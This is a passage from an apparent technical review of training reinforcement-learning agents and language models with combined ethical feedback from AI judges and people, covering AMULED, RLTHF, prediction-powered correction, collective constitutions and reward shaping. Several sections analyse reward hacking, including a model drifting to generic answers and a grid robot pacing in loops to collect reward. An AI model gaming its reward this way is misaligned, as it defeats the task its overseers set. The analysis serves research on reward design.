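A reward model's prediction may be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar examples, or because people's preferences differ. Xu, Lu and colleagues escalate to a stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, only in the first case, because it may add little in the second. If this method were used to train an ethical agent, the reward model would judge familiar dilemmas, even those that deeply divide people. DeepSeek-R1 would judge unfamiliar ones, and training would treat its preference as nearly certain even if people would split 55 to 45.

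A designer could instead have the program send a state to a person when the language model is unsure of its judgement, but models are often confident where people disagree. Suppose people broadly agree about 800 of 1,000 states and are divided over the other 200. If the model is unsure about 5% of the agreed states and 15% of the divided ones, the program sends 40 agreed states and 30 divided ones to a person. A random selection of 70 states would include about 14 divided ones, so using the model's confidence does better than chance, but it still misses 170 of the 200 divided states.

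Disagreement between sources is probably a better trigger for human review. AMULED already calculates how far apart the moral clusters' belief vectors are, and its program could refer a state to people when the average divergence is high. The program could also describe the situation from another party's point of view and refer the state if the verdict changes. Neither test catches a mistake that the model makes consistently, because all five clusters would then agree on the wrong move. People should therefore also judge some states chosen at random.

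### A person at the top of the ladder

Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that the router could also send the most uncertain cases to human annotators. These cases would go from the reward model to the language model and then to a person. This would require a measure of the language model's uncertainty, which they leave to future work.

The number of human judgements could be manageable. The training run compared roughly 117,000 pairs of replies. If 1% of them reached a person and each took a minute, the work would take about 20 hours. The agent could not wait for every answer during training, so the program would more likely add the human labels to the data for the next version of the reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues mention that these labels would also help by covering behaviour missing from the original data.

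Giving one person the final say works well if that person is more likely than the model to know the right answer, for example because the model has misread the grid. If people hold different values, it only replaces the model's verdict with one individual's. It would be better to send such cases to a panel and keep the full distribution of its verdicts.

### Sending people the labels most likely to be wrong

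In another approach, a model labels everything and people then check the most suspicious labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label every comparison and trained a reward model on the results. For each pair, they subtracted the reward model's score for the labelled loser from its score for the labelled winner. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned. A negative gap means the reward model scores the labelled loser higher despite having been trained on that label, often because the label is wrong.

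People then label pairs near the bottom of this ranking. At the very bottom, where the contradiction is strongest, the program reverses the label without asking anyone. The next round of training uses the model labels with large gaps and the human labels, which are repeated several times so that the model labels do not outweigh them. It leaves out the doubtful pairs ranked between these two groups.

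On HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 74.7% of the pairs. With people labelling only 6% of the data, the method's reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on separate test pairs, and each human label added about 16 times as much accuracy as a label on a randomly chosen pair.

The difference carried over to chatbots trained on the labels. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, they beat the starting model in the following shares of comparisons:

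| Labels used for training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% human labels placed at random | 52.5% |
| All human | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% targeted human labels | 58.1% |

The human labels were necessary for a large gain in accuracy, but not sufficient. In a separate test, five rounds without them raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding them without the repetition or the exclusion of doubtful pairs gave 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%.

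Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues think that the targeted labels work better than the fully human ones because the method leaves out noisy and biased data. In ethical data, however, the doubtful pairs may be those on which people disagree. Suppose most labels favour the action that causes least harm, and a few favour keeping a promise even when doing so causes some harm. The reward model learns the common pattern, so the promise-keeping labels rank lowest, and the program may reverse them as errors.

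A consistent bias has the opposite effect. If GPT-4o always labels inaction as the better choice, the reward model learns that pattern and the biased labels rise to the top of the ranking. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ask people about a sample from the top, but it contains fewer than one pair in a thousand. That sample can show that the model gets the whole task wrong, but could easily miss a bias that affects a few kinds of dilemma.

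Human labels can also guide the model while it judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks up human-labelled comparisons similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt as examples. For moral questions, "similar" is hard to define. Two stories about hospitals may share most of their words but raise different issues, and a story about a hospital may raise the same issue as one about a school if both involve a broken promise.

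### Correcting the model's average with a human sample

The methods above try to find the items that need a person. A different use of human judgements is to measure how far the model is off on average and subtract the error. Statisticians call the technique *prediction-powered inference*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

corrected average = model's average on the large set − average of (model's verdict − human verdict) on the sample

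Suppose a language model judges 10,000 of a robot's moves and finds 70% acceptable. People then judge a random sample of 200 of these moves. The model accepted 144 moves in the sample, or 72%, and people accept 120, or 60%. The model's acceptance rate is therefore 12 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate for all the moves is 70 − 12 = 58%.

The human sample alone would have given 60%. The correction lowers this slightly because the sample happened to contain more moves that the model accepts than the large set does. It also reduces the standard error from 3.5 points to about 2.7, if the 24 extra acceptances are the difference between 28 moves that only the model accepted and 4 that only people accepted. Reaching the same precision without the model would have taken about 320 human judgements.

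*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight λ:

corrected average = λ × model's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − λ × model's verdict) on the sample

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. In the example, the best λ is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 58.5% with a standard error of 2.6 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels required falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's verdicts and the human ones. Here R² is 0.45, so using the model reduces the number of human labels required by about 45%.

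The method does not depend on the model's confidence, which helps with contested questions. If the model accepts every move of a certain kind but people accept such moves only 55% of the time, the corrected average is 55%. But the model then does not reduce the number of human labels needed, because its verdicts are all the same and give no information about which of those moves people accept. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), poor predictions can even make the estimate worse. A model may also predict well in some situations and badly in others.

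*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the sample must come from the same population as the large set. Judgements collected by escalation do not meet this condition. If people had judged only the 200 moves the model was least certain about, they might have found it too lenient by 30 points on those moves. Subtracting 30 from 70 would give 40%, which is far too low. Most versions of the method also assume that earlier answers do not affect which items people judge next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) drops this assumption, but it covers ranking language models, not judging actions.

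Designers also have to decide how to divide the human labels between training the model judge and measuring its errors, because a label used for training can no longer measure those errors fairly. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) looks for the best split. The tests closest to moral judgement concern hate speech and opinion in news sentences. In one of them, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) used human judgements of 300 comments to correct a model's labels for 2,974. It reports that the model's probabilities work better for this than its yes-or-no labels.

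The main limitation for reinforcement learning is that the formula corrects an average, while the agent needs a reward for each action. A designer who knows that the model is too lenient by 12 points on average still does not know which actions it should have rejected. The designer could estimate the error separately for each kind of situation and adjust the rewards accordingly. However, with 200 human judgements split evenly over ten kinds, each estimate would use only 20 judgements and have a standard error of about 8.5 points.

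### People write the principles, models apply them

People can also decide only the rules and leave a model to judge each case. In Constitutional AI, the developers chose written principles and a model used them to compare replies. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for principles instead. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, who voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the researchers had 275 statements and 38,252 votes.

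A simple majority would have let a large group outvote a smaller one. The researchers therefore used the pattern of votes to sort participants into opinion groups, of which there were two, and scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement supported by 98% of one group and 50% of the other scores 0.49, while one supported by 90% of each scores 0.81. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as the one Anthropic had written for its Claude models, rather than for any ethical reason.

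The score also depends on the number of groups. With three groups and 90% support in each, it would be 0.73 and the statement would barely pass. Minorities that don't form their own group get little protection. If 5% of each group objects strongly and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.90. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is accurate for these minorities, but the formula does protect a minority large and distinct enough to be a group.

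The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

### What is lost between principle and verdict

Participants wrote general statements such as "AI should be respectful", which the researchers turned into instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Two replies can both be respectful enough to satisfy the original statement, but the model has to rank them to follow the instruction. It may therefore prefer the more deferential reply even if nobody asked for more deference.

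A greater loss is people's judgement on conflicts between principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues included each principle independently of the others and left the trade-offs to the model. In the milk grid, nearly everyone might agree that the robot should comfort crying babies and that it should not wake sleeping ones, so both principles would easily pass the cut-off. But neither principle determines whether the robot may wake one baby to reach three others, which is the decision people would disagree about.

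The cut-off also removes the statements that divide the groups, so the constitution gives the least guidance on the most disputed questions. Huang, Liao and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and applying those with more support more often during training. They did not measure how closely the model follows each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained on constitutions.

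Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic has since moved away from a simple list of principles. The new document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Anthropic still surveys the public, and asked 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and how governments should regulate it (Anthropic, 2026). Those answers can inform company policy, but they are too general to settle how a model should judge a particular case.

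OpenAI instead asked people to judge cases. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to a series of sensitive prompts. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

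The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the rules in two ways. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote proposals after reading the participants' answers, and a model checked the proposals against the reasons participants had given. OpenAI then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The researchers did not show the final proposals to the participants, so a rule could misrepresent the judgements it was based on.

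The same participants also rated criteria for replies to each prompt, from −10 for something to avoid to 10 for something the reply should do, and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, combined these into a score for each reply. Every criterion that the reply meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and the total is divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root limits the influence of numbers. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, as much as one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10. The full set keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion asks the reply to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another asks for the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps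 at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views.

With both versions, when two new replies had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Criteria written for one case leave the model less to interpret than a general principle does, but they still predict a group's average preference better than an individual member's. They also have to be collected again for each new prompt, whereas a constitution applies to situations nobody has described.

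## Turning a combined judgement into a reward

A merged belief vector compares the actions in one state, but an agent learns from the sum of its rewards over an episode. Converting the vector into rewards can therefore spoil the training even if every judgement was sound.

### AMULED's fine-tuning reward

For the ethical training, AMULED starts from a copy of the base policy and uses a new reward at each step:

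reward = −λ × KL(new policy, base policy) + merged belief in the action taken

The merged belief comes from the weighting and Dempster's rule described earlier. Dubey and colleagues replace the task reward with the KL penalty because the base policy can already reach the milk, so an agent that stays close to it should still get there. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much ethical behaviour is worth relative to the task reward. Their hand-written alternative for the road environment gave a reward of 400 for each rescue and 20 for each step in the same lane, and the task doesn't determine those numbers. The drawback is that the agent no longer learns from the task itself. If it stops reaching the milk, it loses reward only for departing from the base policy.

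The weight λ sets the price of such departures. Suppose the base policy moves right with probability 0.8 and up with probability 0.2. Moving right would wake a baby, and the merged beliefs are 0.1 for right and 0.9 for up. If this were the agent's only decision, the policy with the highest average reward would give each action a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(merged belief / λ)

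| λ | Probability of moving up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.21 |

If λ is too small, the agent follows the judges almost completely, including their mistakes, and may lose its skill at the task, while too large a λ means the ethical feedback hardly changes the agent. Dubey and colleagues tried a range of values and found the best trade-off at 2.5. They give no formal guarantee that training converges or that the agent stays within safety limits.

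In the example, a λ of 2.5 raises the probability of moving up only from 0.20 to 0.26, yet AMULED's agents changed their behaviour considerably. One possible reason is that a move also affects later rewards. Another is that the penalty may be calculated as the divergence between the two policies in a state, which is the same whichever action the agent takes. PPO learns by comparing actions, so this penalty does not pull the policy back towards the base policy in that state. It only discourages the agent from visiting states where the two policies differ. Many programs instead use the logarithm of the ratio between the new and base probabilities of the action taken, which has the same average but differs between actions. The two versions may need different values of λ.

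The penalty also depends on how far the agent departs from the base policy's action probabilities, even when the change doesn't hurt task performance. Suppose the base policy has learned to go right first and gives moving up a probability of 0.01. Always moving up incurs a penalty of λ × log(100), which is 11.5 when λ is 2.5, although both routes reach the milk equally fast. The merged belief can add at most 1 per step, so the agent would need many better steps later to make up for the penalty.

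### Rewards that are always positive

Merged beliefs are never negative, so before the penalty every extra step adds reward. This is harmless in the driving task, where every drive lasts 300 steps. In the milk grid, however, both the trip and the rewards end when the robot reaches the milk.

Suppose the robot stands next to the milk. The merged belief is 0.05 for stepping away and, from the next cell, 0.85 for stepping back. Each loop gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the robot where it was, while fetching the milk gives at most 1, once. Without a penalty, the robot gets more reward by pacing back and forth. If the base policy steps away with a probability of 0.01, a policy that always steps away incurs a penalty of λ × 4.6 each time. Assuming the step back has no penalty, the loop gives a net reward whenever λ is below about 0.2. A designer who lowers λ to give ethics more influence may therefore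 get an agent that never finishes the task. Dubey and colleagues do not discuss this risk.

Belief vectors also make some states more valuable than others for no ethical reason. The best move in a clear case may have a merged belief of 0.97, but in a dilemma with two equally good moves, the agent can earn only 0.5. The agent can therefore increase its reward by avoiding dilemmas, which may mean avoiding the babies who need help. Raising the beliefs to a high power, as AMULED does, widens the difference between clear and less clear cases.

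Subtracting the average belief of 0.25 from every reward would still let the loop earn −0.20 + 0.60 = 0.40. Subtracting the highest belief in each state works better. The best move then always earns 0, every other move earns less, and the loop earns −0.80 if entering the milk also has a belief of 0.85. But rewards that are never positive can teach an agent to end an episode early, which would be dangerous on a road where a crash ended the drive.

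### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward designers met such loops long before language models became judges. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known faults in shaped rewards arise when the added reward lacks a particular form. To get that form, the designer gives every state a number Φ, called its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in it:

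shaping reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If the potential is minus the number of steps to the milk and γ is 1 for simplicity, a step closer earns 1, a step away loses 1, and a loop earns nothing overall. Over a whole trip, all but the first and last potentials cancel, so every route from the start to the milk receives the same total extra reward. The agent is therefore rewarded immediately for approaching the milk, without any change to which policy is best.

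*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make an inferior policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this work by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies.

This guarantee is usually unwelcome for ethical feedback. Suppose a designer sets the potential to the number of babies calmed minus the number woken. The guarantee requires the potential to be zero when the trip ends, so a robot that calms five babies and wakes none collects 5 points on the way and loses them all on its last step. The 3,432 shortest routes remain equally good, but the designer wanted the robot to prefer some of them, or even to take a longer one.

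Potential-based shaping is still useful once the designer has chosen an ethical reward that does change the best policy. For example, a potential that rises as the robot approaches a crying baby would help it discover sooner that comforting the baby is rewarded, and the robot would gain nothing by circling the baby.

### Reward, filter or constraint

A combined judgement can also steer the agent without entering the reward. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* tested this in 25 text adventure games, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types what to do. The games award points for solving puzzles and often reward harm or don't penalize it. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral according to the researchers' annotations.

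The agent used one language model to suggest actions and a neural network to estimate each action's Q-value, the future score expected after it. A classifier trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS scored how immoral each action was. If that score exceeded a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the Q-value, which in practice banned the action. The researchers compared this filter with a penalty of 0.5 in the reward. They measured harm to others by giving each immoral act a severity from 1 to 3 and adding up the severities over an episode.

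| Method | Harm per episode | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No moral judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Filter with threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Filter without threshold | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Filter with perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward penalty with perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The filter with a threshold reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its averages.) Without the threshold, the program subtracted ten times the classifier's score from every action. Two harmless actions with scores of 0.05 and 0.25 would lose 0.5 and 2.5, and this difference could easily make the agent choose the less useful one. The threshold removes this noise, but it also penalizes a minor wrong as heavily as a murder.

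The comparison between filter and reward is not quite fair, because subtracting 10 from a Q-value is much stronger than subtracting 0.5 from a reward. A larger penalty might have narrowed the gap. But the filter also has the advantage of working from the start of training, while an agent that learns from penalties has to commit the harm first.

The agents also earned less than 4% of the available points. The expert walkthroughs earned all of them and had a harm score of 14.12, so a stricter filter might block an agent that got further into the games.

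When the researchers replaced the commonsense classifier with one trained on the utilitarian part of ETHICS, total harm rose to 2.44, but harm from the most severe acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040. They suggest combining the two classifiers, since a utilitarian model could also encourage helpful actions.

AMULED's belief vectors would not work well in such a filter. In a state with four equally good moves, each has a belief of 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 would ban them all. A filter needs a judgement of whether each action is permissible, and the judge must be available whenever the agent acts. AMULED needs its language model only during training, so the finished agent can act as quickly as any other.

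A *constraint* limits how much harm an agent may do, whereas a penalty lets it do more harm if it gains enough reward elsewhere. An agent that may wake at most one baby per trip on average must keep to this limit however much time it loses. A common way to train such an agent is to raise the penalty for waking babies while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent does not.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Dargasz (2025), illustrates the choice of limits with a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot might push people off the bridge, and people who fall into the water will drown unless it rescues them. If the limit for both harms is zero, the robot may have no permitted action when it can reach a drowning person only by pushing somebody off the bridge. Allowing one drowning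 but no pushing gives priority to avoiding harm that the robot itself causes. Choosing the limits is therefore an ethical judgement, as is choosing λ and c.

Constraints also work better for prohibitions than for some duties. If people are stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, the robot should rescue them eventually. No single step breaks this duty, so a rule that blocks forbidden steps cannot enforce it.

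Dargasz also describes a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that keeps ethics in the reward and looks for the smallest weight on the ethical reward at which every optimal policy is also ethically optimal. A designer who wants ethics to come first can use this weight as c. The ethical reward must already be correct, because a mistake in it would also take precedence over the task.

### Feedback in the form of reasons

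An agent that receives a reward of −1 can tell that something was wrong but not what. If the delivery robot receives it for stepping south while someone is drowning, the cause could be the place, the direction or the person in the water. The robot needs many more examples to find out. Dargasz proposes that the judge instead return an obligation and the fact that creates it, such as "rescue the person, because someone is in the water".

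The robot stores this as a rule that applies wherever the same fact holds. In each state, it checks which morally relevant facts are present and uses its rules to derive its obligations. An obligation to achieve something, such as a rescue, activates a separate policy trained for that goal. A prohibition, such as one against pushing anyone off the bridge, activates a filter that removes unsafe actions while the robot continues its delivery.

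Two obligations conflict if no available action satisfies both. The robot then follows the one with higher priority, or picks one at random if it has not learned a priority. If the judge disagrees with the choice, the robot ranks the judge's reason above those it had acted on. Suppose the robot avoids pushing past somebody on the bridge and a person drowns. The judge can name the drowning person as the reason to act differently, and the robot will then rank rescuing people above not pushing them.

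Dargasz's prototype learned to derive obligations from such feedback and act on them in simulated bridge worlds. The judge was a rule-based program, and the environment supplied the relevant facts, so the tests did not require recognising them. Dargasz acknowledges that the method neglects consequences and their probabilities. A small chance of knocking someone into shallow water, for example, should count for less than a near-certain death.

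Using several judges would create another problem, because each correction currently adds a priority and never removes one. If one judge ranks rescuing above not pushing and another ranks them the other way round, the robot ends up with both priorities. The aggregation rules covered so far combine numbers or rankings of actions, so the designer would need a separate rule for combining reasons. But the designer could see exactly which principle the judges disagree about, which AMULED's merged vector does not show.

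### When reinforcement learning undid supervised training

In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) tried to train language models to reason well under each of the five theories in ETHICS. They began with supervised training on 3,000 labelled examples. The model then wrote justifications for its verdicts, and they used PPO to train it on a judge's scores. In one version, the judge was a small reward model trained on an AI model's preferences between justifications. In the other, a larger language model, GPT-OSS, gave the scores directly.

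The table shows how often the models' verdicts matched the human labels.

| Stage | Virtue ethics | Justice | Commonsense morality | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.46% | 57.94% | 51.99% | 51.24% | 33.27% |
| After supervised training | 78.61% | 61.45% | 62.73% | 48.50% | 96.93% |
| After PPO with a reward model | 56.40% | 59.45% | 52.34% | 51.92% | 32.24% |
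| After PPO with a direct judge | 56.56% | 56.96% | 51.31% | 51.38% | 33.55% |

Supervised training helped with every theory except deontology. The utilitarian figure is probably inflated, because an option's position in that part of the data revealed the answer. The gains had almost disappeared after reinforcement learning.

Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues found that both judges scored even well-reasoned answers only 0.0 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suspect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Generic answers with little ethical reasoning may have scored better than good ones, so the model returned to them. They also think the model was too weak to justify its answers to the standard the judges applied.

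Their own comparisons cast doubt on the first explanation. A model that hacks its reward should score well with the reward model it was trained on. Yet the reward model preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the supervised model's in only 15% to 29% of cases for deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality, and in just under half for virtue ethics and justice. For those last two, the reward model could barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, but this does not show that the PPO-trained model exploited that weakness.

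Low scores alone do no harm, because PPO compares each answer's reward with an estimate of the expected reward. They are a problem if good and bad answers receive nearly the same score, since random variation then hides the difference. A KL penalty makes this worse because, as in the two-action example, small differences in reward leave the policy close to the penalty's reference model. If that was the original model and not the supervised one, training would have moved the verdicts back towards the original model's.

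The results fit this explanation. All ten PPO accuracies are within about 1.5 percentage points of the original model's, even for utilitarianism, where the original model did much worse than a coin toss. Starting PPO from the original model by mistake would also produce this pattern. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues first reproduced an earlier experiment on summaries, which makes a general programming error less likely. However, they report no test that rules out either explanation in the ethical runs.

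The judges may also have rewarded the wrong quality. The reward models learned which justification was more persuasive and better suited to the theory, while the table measures whether the verdict was right. For virtue ethics and justice, the reward models preferred the answers labelled as worse in 71% and 94% of test pairs, respectively. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues explain that these answers were more detailed, and they counted the preferences as correct. Training a model on such scores encourages longer answers but does not necessarily improve its judgement.

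A second judge not used in training could help distinguish these explanations. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge; if both fall, the training is failing.

### A reward tied to the verdict

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, had more success with a reward that depended mainly on the decision. They used dilemmas with two possible actions and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which action a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for each theory. Each answer earned

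- 3 points for choosing the action that fitted the theory, −1 for choosing the other and −3 for an unclear decision
- 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in the reasoning, up to a total of 2.

A correct decision without any keywords earns a reward of 3, while a wrong one with the maximum keyword bonus earns 1. An and Du conclude that the keywords cannot lead the model to imitate a theory's language while deciding against it. This holds when a right answer is compared with a wrong one. But in their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes four answers to the same dilemma, and those that score above the group's average are reinforced. If all four decisions are wrong and the answers contain 0, 2, 4 and 7 keywords, the rewards are −1, −0.4, 0.2 and 1, so the training reinforces the two answers with the most keywords.

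An and Du trained each model on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, then tested it on 50 others without mentioning any theory in the prompt. The alignment score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the one for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. The original model already favoured virtue ethics, with a score of 0.586, and this score fell during training towards that theory.

An and Du calculate how often the model chooses the actions that fit each theory, then apply an exponential conversion that makes the three scores sum to 1, so the scores are not percentages of correct decisions. For example, if the shares were 0.80, 0.40 and 0.40 and the conversion first divided them by 0.1, the leading theory would score 0.96. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because An and Du report the best score reached at any point in training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas. The deontological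 model peaked halfway through training and then got worse. Claude supplied the labels, so a high score shows agreement with Claude's reading of a theory, which a philosopher might dispute.

Even so, the two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. In *MoralReason*, the right decision always earned at least 2 points more than the wrong one, and the test measured the same thing as the main part of the reward. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues' judges scored the quality of a justification within a narrow range, and the test measured something else. The models, data and training methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

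An and Du trained each model on one theory, but a merged belief could replace their fixed label. If the merged belief in an action is b, its average reward would be 3b − (1 − b) = 4b − 1. With beliefs of 0.95 and 0.05, the two actions earn 2.8 and −0.8, which is a strong signal. With beliefs of 0.55 and 0.45, they earn 1.2 and 0.8, so the model learns little from a question on which its judges are divided. The keyword bonus of up to 2 points would then outweigh the 0.4-point difference between the actions, so the designer would have to reduce the bonus.

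## What agents trained on combined ethical feedback did

Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED in the milk grid and in a driving simulation, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They ran each condition 50 times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They also compared AMULED with every other condition and gave a p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two were equally good. Values below 0.05 usually count as significant.

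### Results in the milk grid

| Training | Steps to the milk | Crying babies reached (of 5) | Sleeping babies woken (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only (base policy) | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Task reward plus hand-written shaping | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| "Human" feedback | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

AMULED's agent reached nearly all the crying babies, woke fewer than one sleeping baby per trip and took about as long as the base policy. Every trip takes an even number of steps unless the robot bumps into a wall, so an average of 14.2 steps suggests that about one trip in ten included a two-step detour.

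In their abstract, Dubey and colleagues report "only a 5.1% increase in path length", but their table shows that AMULED's path was 5.1% shorter than that of the "human" feedback agent, which took 14.9 steps. The table marks improvements with a plus sign, which may explain the error, and the body of the article correctly reports fewer steps. The 5.1% difference was not significant (p = 0.069). AMULED's path was about 1% longer than the base policy's.

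The abstract's other figures for the grid also compare AMULED's agent with the "human" feedback agent. AMULED's agent attended 63.1% more crying babies and disturbed 60.3% fewer sleeping ones. Compared with the base policy, it attended about a fifth more crying babies and disturbed about 85% fewer sleeping ones.

With the hand-written reward, the robot made perfect trips, comforting all five crying babies without waking any sleeping ones or taking extra steps. The grid therefore contains a route that satisfies every goal, and the robot never has to trade one baby's comfort for another's. The experiment tests whether the merged feedback leads the robot to such a route. It can't show how AMULED settles a conflict between moral theories, because a perfect trip doesn't obviously conflict with any of the five clusters.

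### The simulated "human" baseline

The "human" feedback came from rules that Dubey and colleagues wrote, so AMULED's advantage over it is not evidence of how AMULED would compare with feedback from real raters.

The simulated feedback was also a weak baseline. The rules favoured comforting babies, yet the agent trained on them reached fewer crying babies than the base policy, which had received no ethical feedback. In the driving task, the agent rescued fewer people than the simulated drivers whose behaviour supplied its feedback. The agent evidently did not fully learn the rules. Dubey and colleagues mention that their approach is sensitive to the number of feedback samples available, which may be part of the reason.

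The AMULED paper also cites its agent's agreement with this baseline as evidence that the agent learned the intended values. But the two agents behaved quite differently: AMULED's reached 4.9 crying babies, while the baseline agent reached 3.0. The same result cannot show both that AMULED matches the baseline and that AMULED outperforms it.

### Driving and Rescuing

Dubey and colleagues adapted the five-lane road from Wu and Lin's work. The agent drives faster than the surrounding traffic and at each step can steer left, steer right or go straight. Its state covers only its own lane and the lanes on either side. According to the prompt in Dubey and colleagues' preprint, the agent collides with a car if it comes within 1 unit of it, and can rescue a woman from within 3 units. A rescue takes no time.

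Avoiding collisions is the main goal. Rescuing women and changing lanes as little as possible are secondary goals. Unlike the goals in the milk grid, these can conflict. In the preprint's sample prompt, the left lane contains a woman who is close enough to rescue, but also a car that the agent could hit.

| Training | Collisions per drive | Lane changes | Women rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only (base policy) | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
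| Task reward plus hand-written shaping | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| "Human" feedback | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
| AMULED | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |

AMULED's agent rescued more than twice as many women as the base policy, but had one more collision per drive and changed lanes more than three times as often. All three differences were significant. Nobody judged whether the extra rescues, about eight, were worth the extra collision.

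The lane changes probably occurred because the language model's prompt does not mention steady driving as a goal. The prompt makes avoiding collisions the first priority and identifies which lanes allow a rescue, but it provides no particular basis for the five clusters to favour staying in lane. Only the penalty for departing from the base policy encouraged that.

The hand-written reward, which gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for each step without a lane change, led to the most rescues and by far the most collisions. Compared with the base policy, the agent trained on it made about 151 more lane changes, which lost it about 3,000 points, and 13 more rescues, which gained it about 5,300. Its erratic driving therefore raised its total reward, at least before counting collisions. Dubey and colleagues tried several values of the KL penalty weight for AMULED but report only one set of weights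 for the hand-written reward. Different weights might have made the hand-written reward more competitive.

The article also understates the difference between the two agents. It reports that AMULED rescued 2.4% fewer women than the agent trained on the hand-written reward, but the averages in its table give 29% fewer. The 2.4% is the difference in lane changes between AMULED and the agent trained on "human" feedback.

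### One moral cluster at a time

Dubey and colleagues also trained agents on the beliefs of a single cluster. The prompt for the "moral agent" in the last row asked the model to behave morally without choosing a cluster.

| Judge | Steps to milk | Crying reached | Sleeping woken | Collisions | Lane changes | Women rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMULED, all five | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
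| Consequentialist | 14.0 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| Deontological | 14.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| Virtue | 14.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 74.5 | 14.7 |
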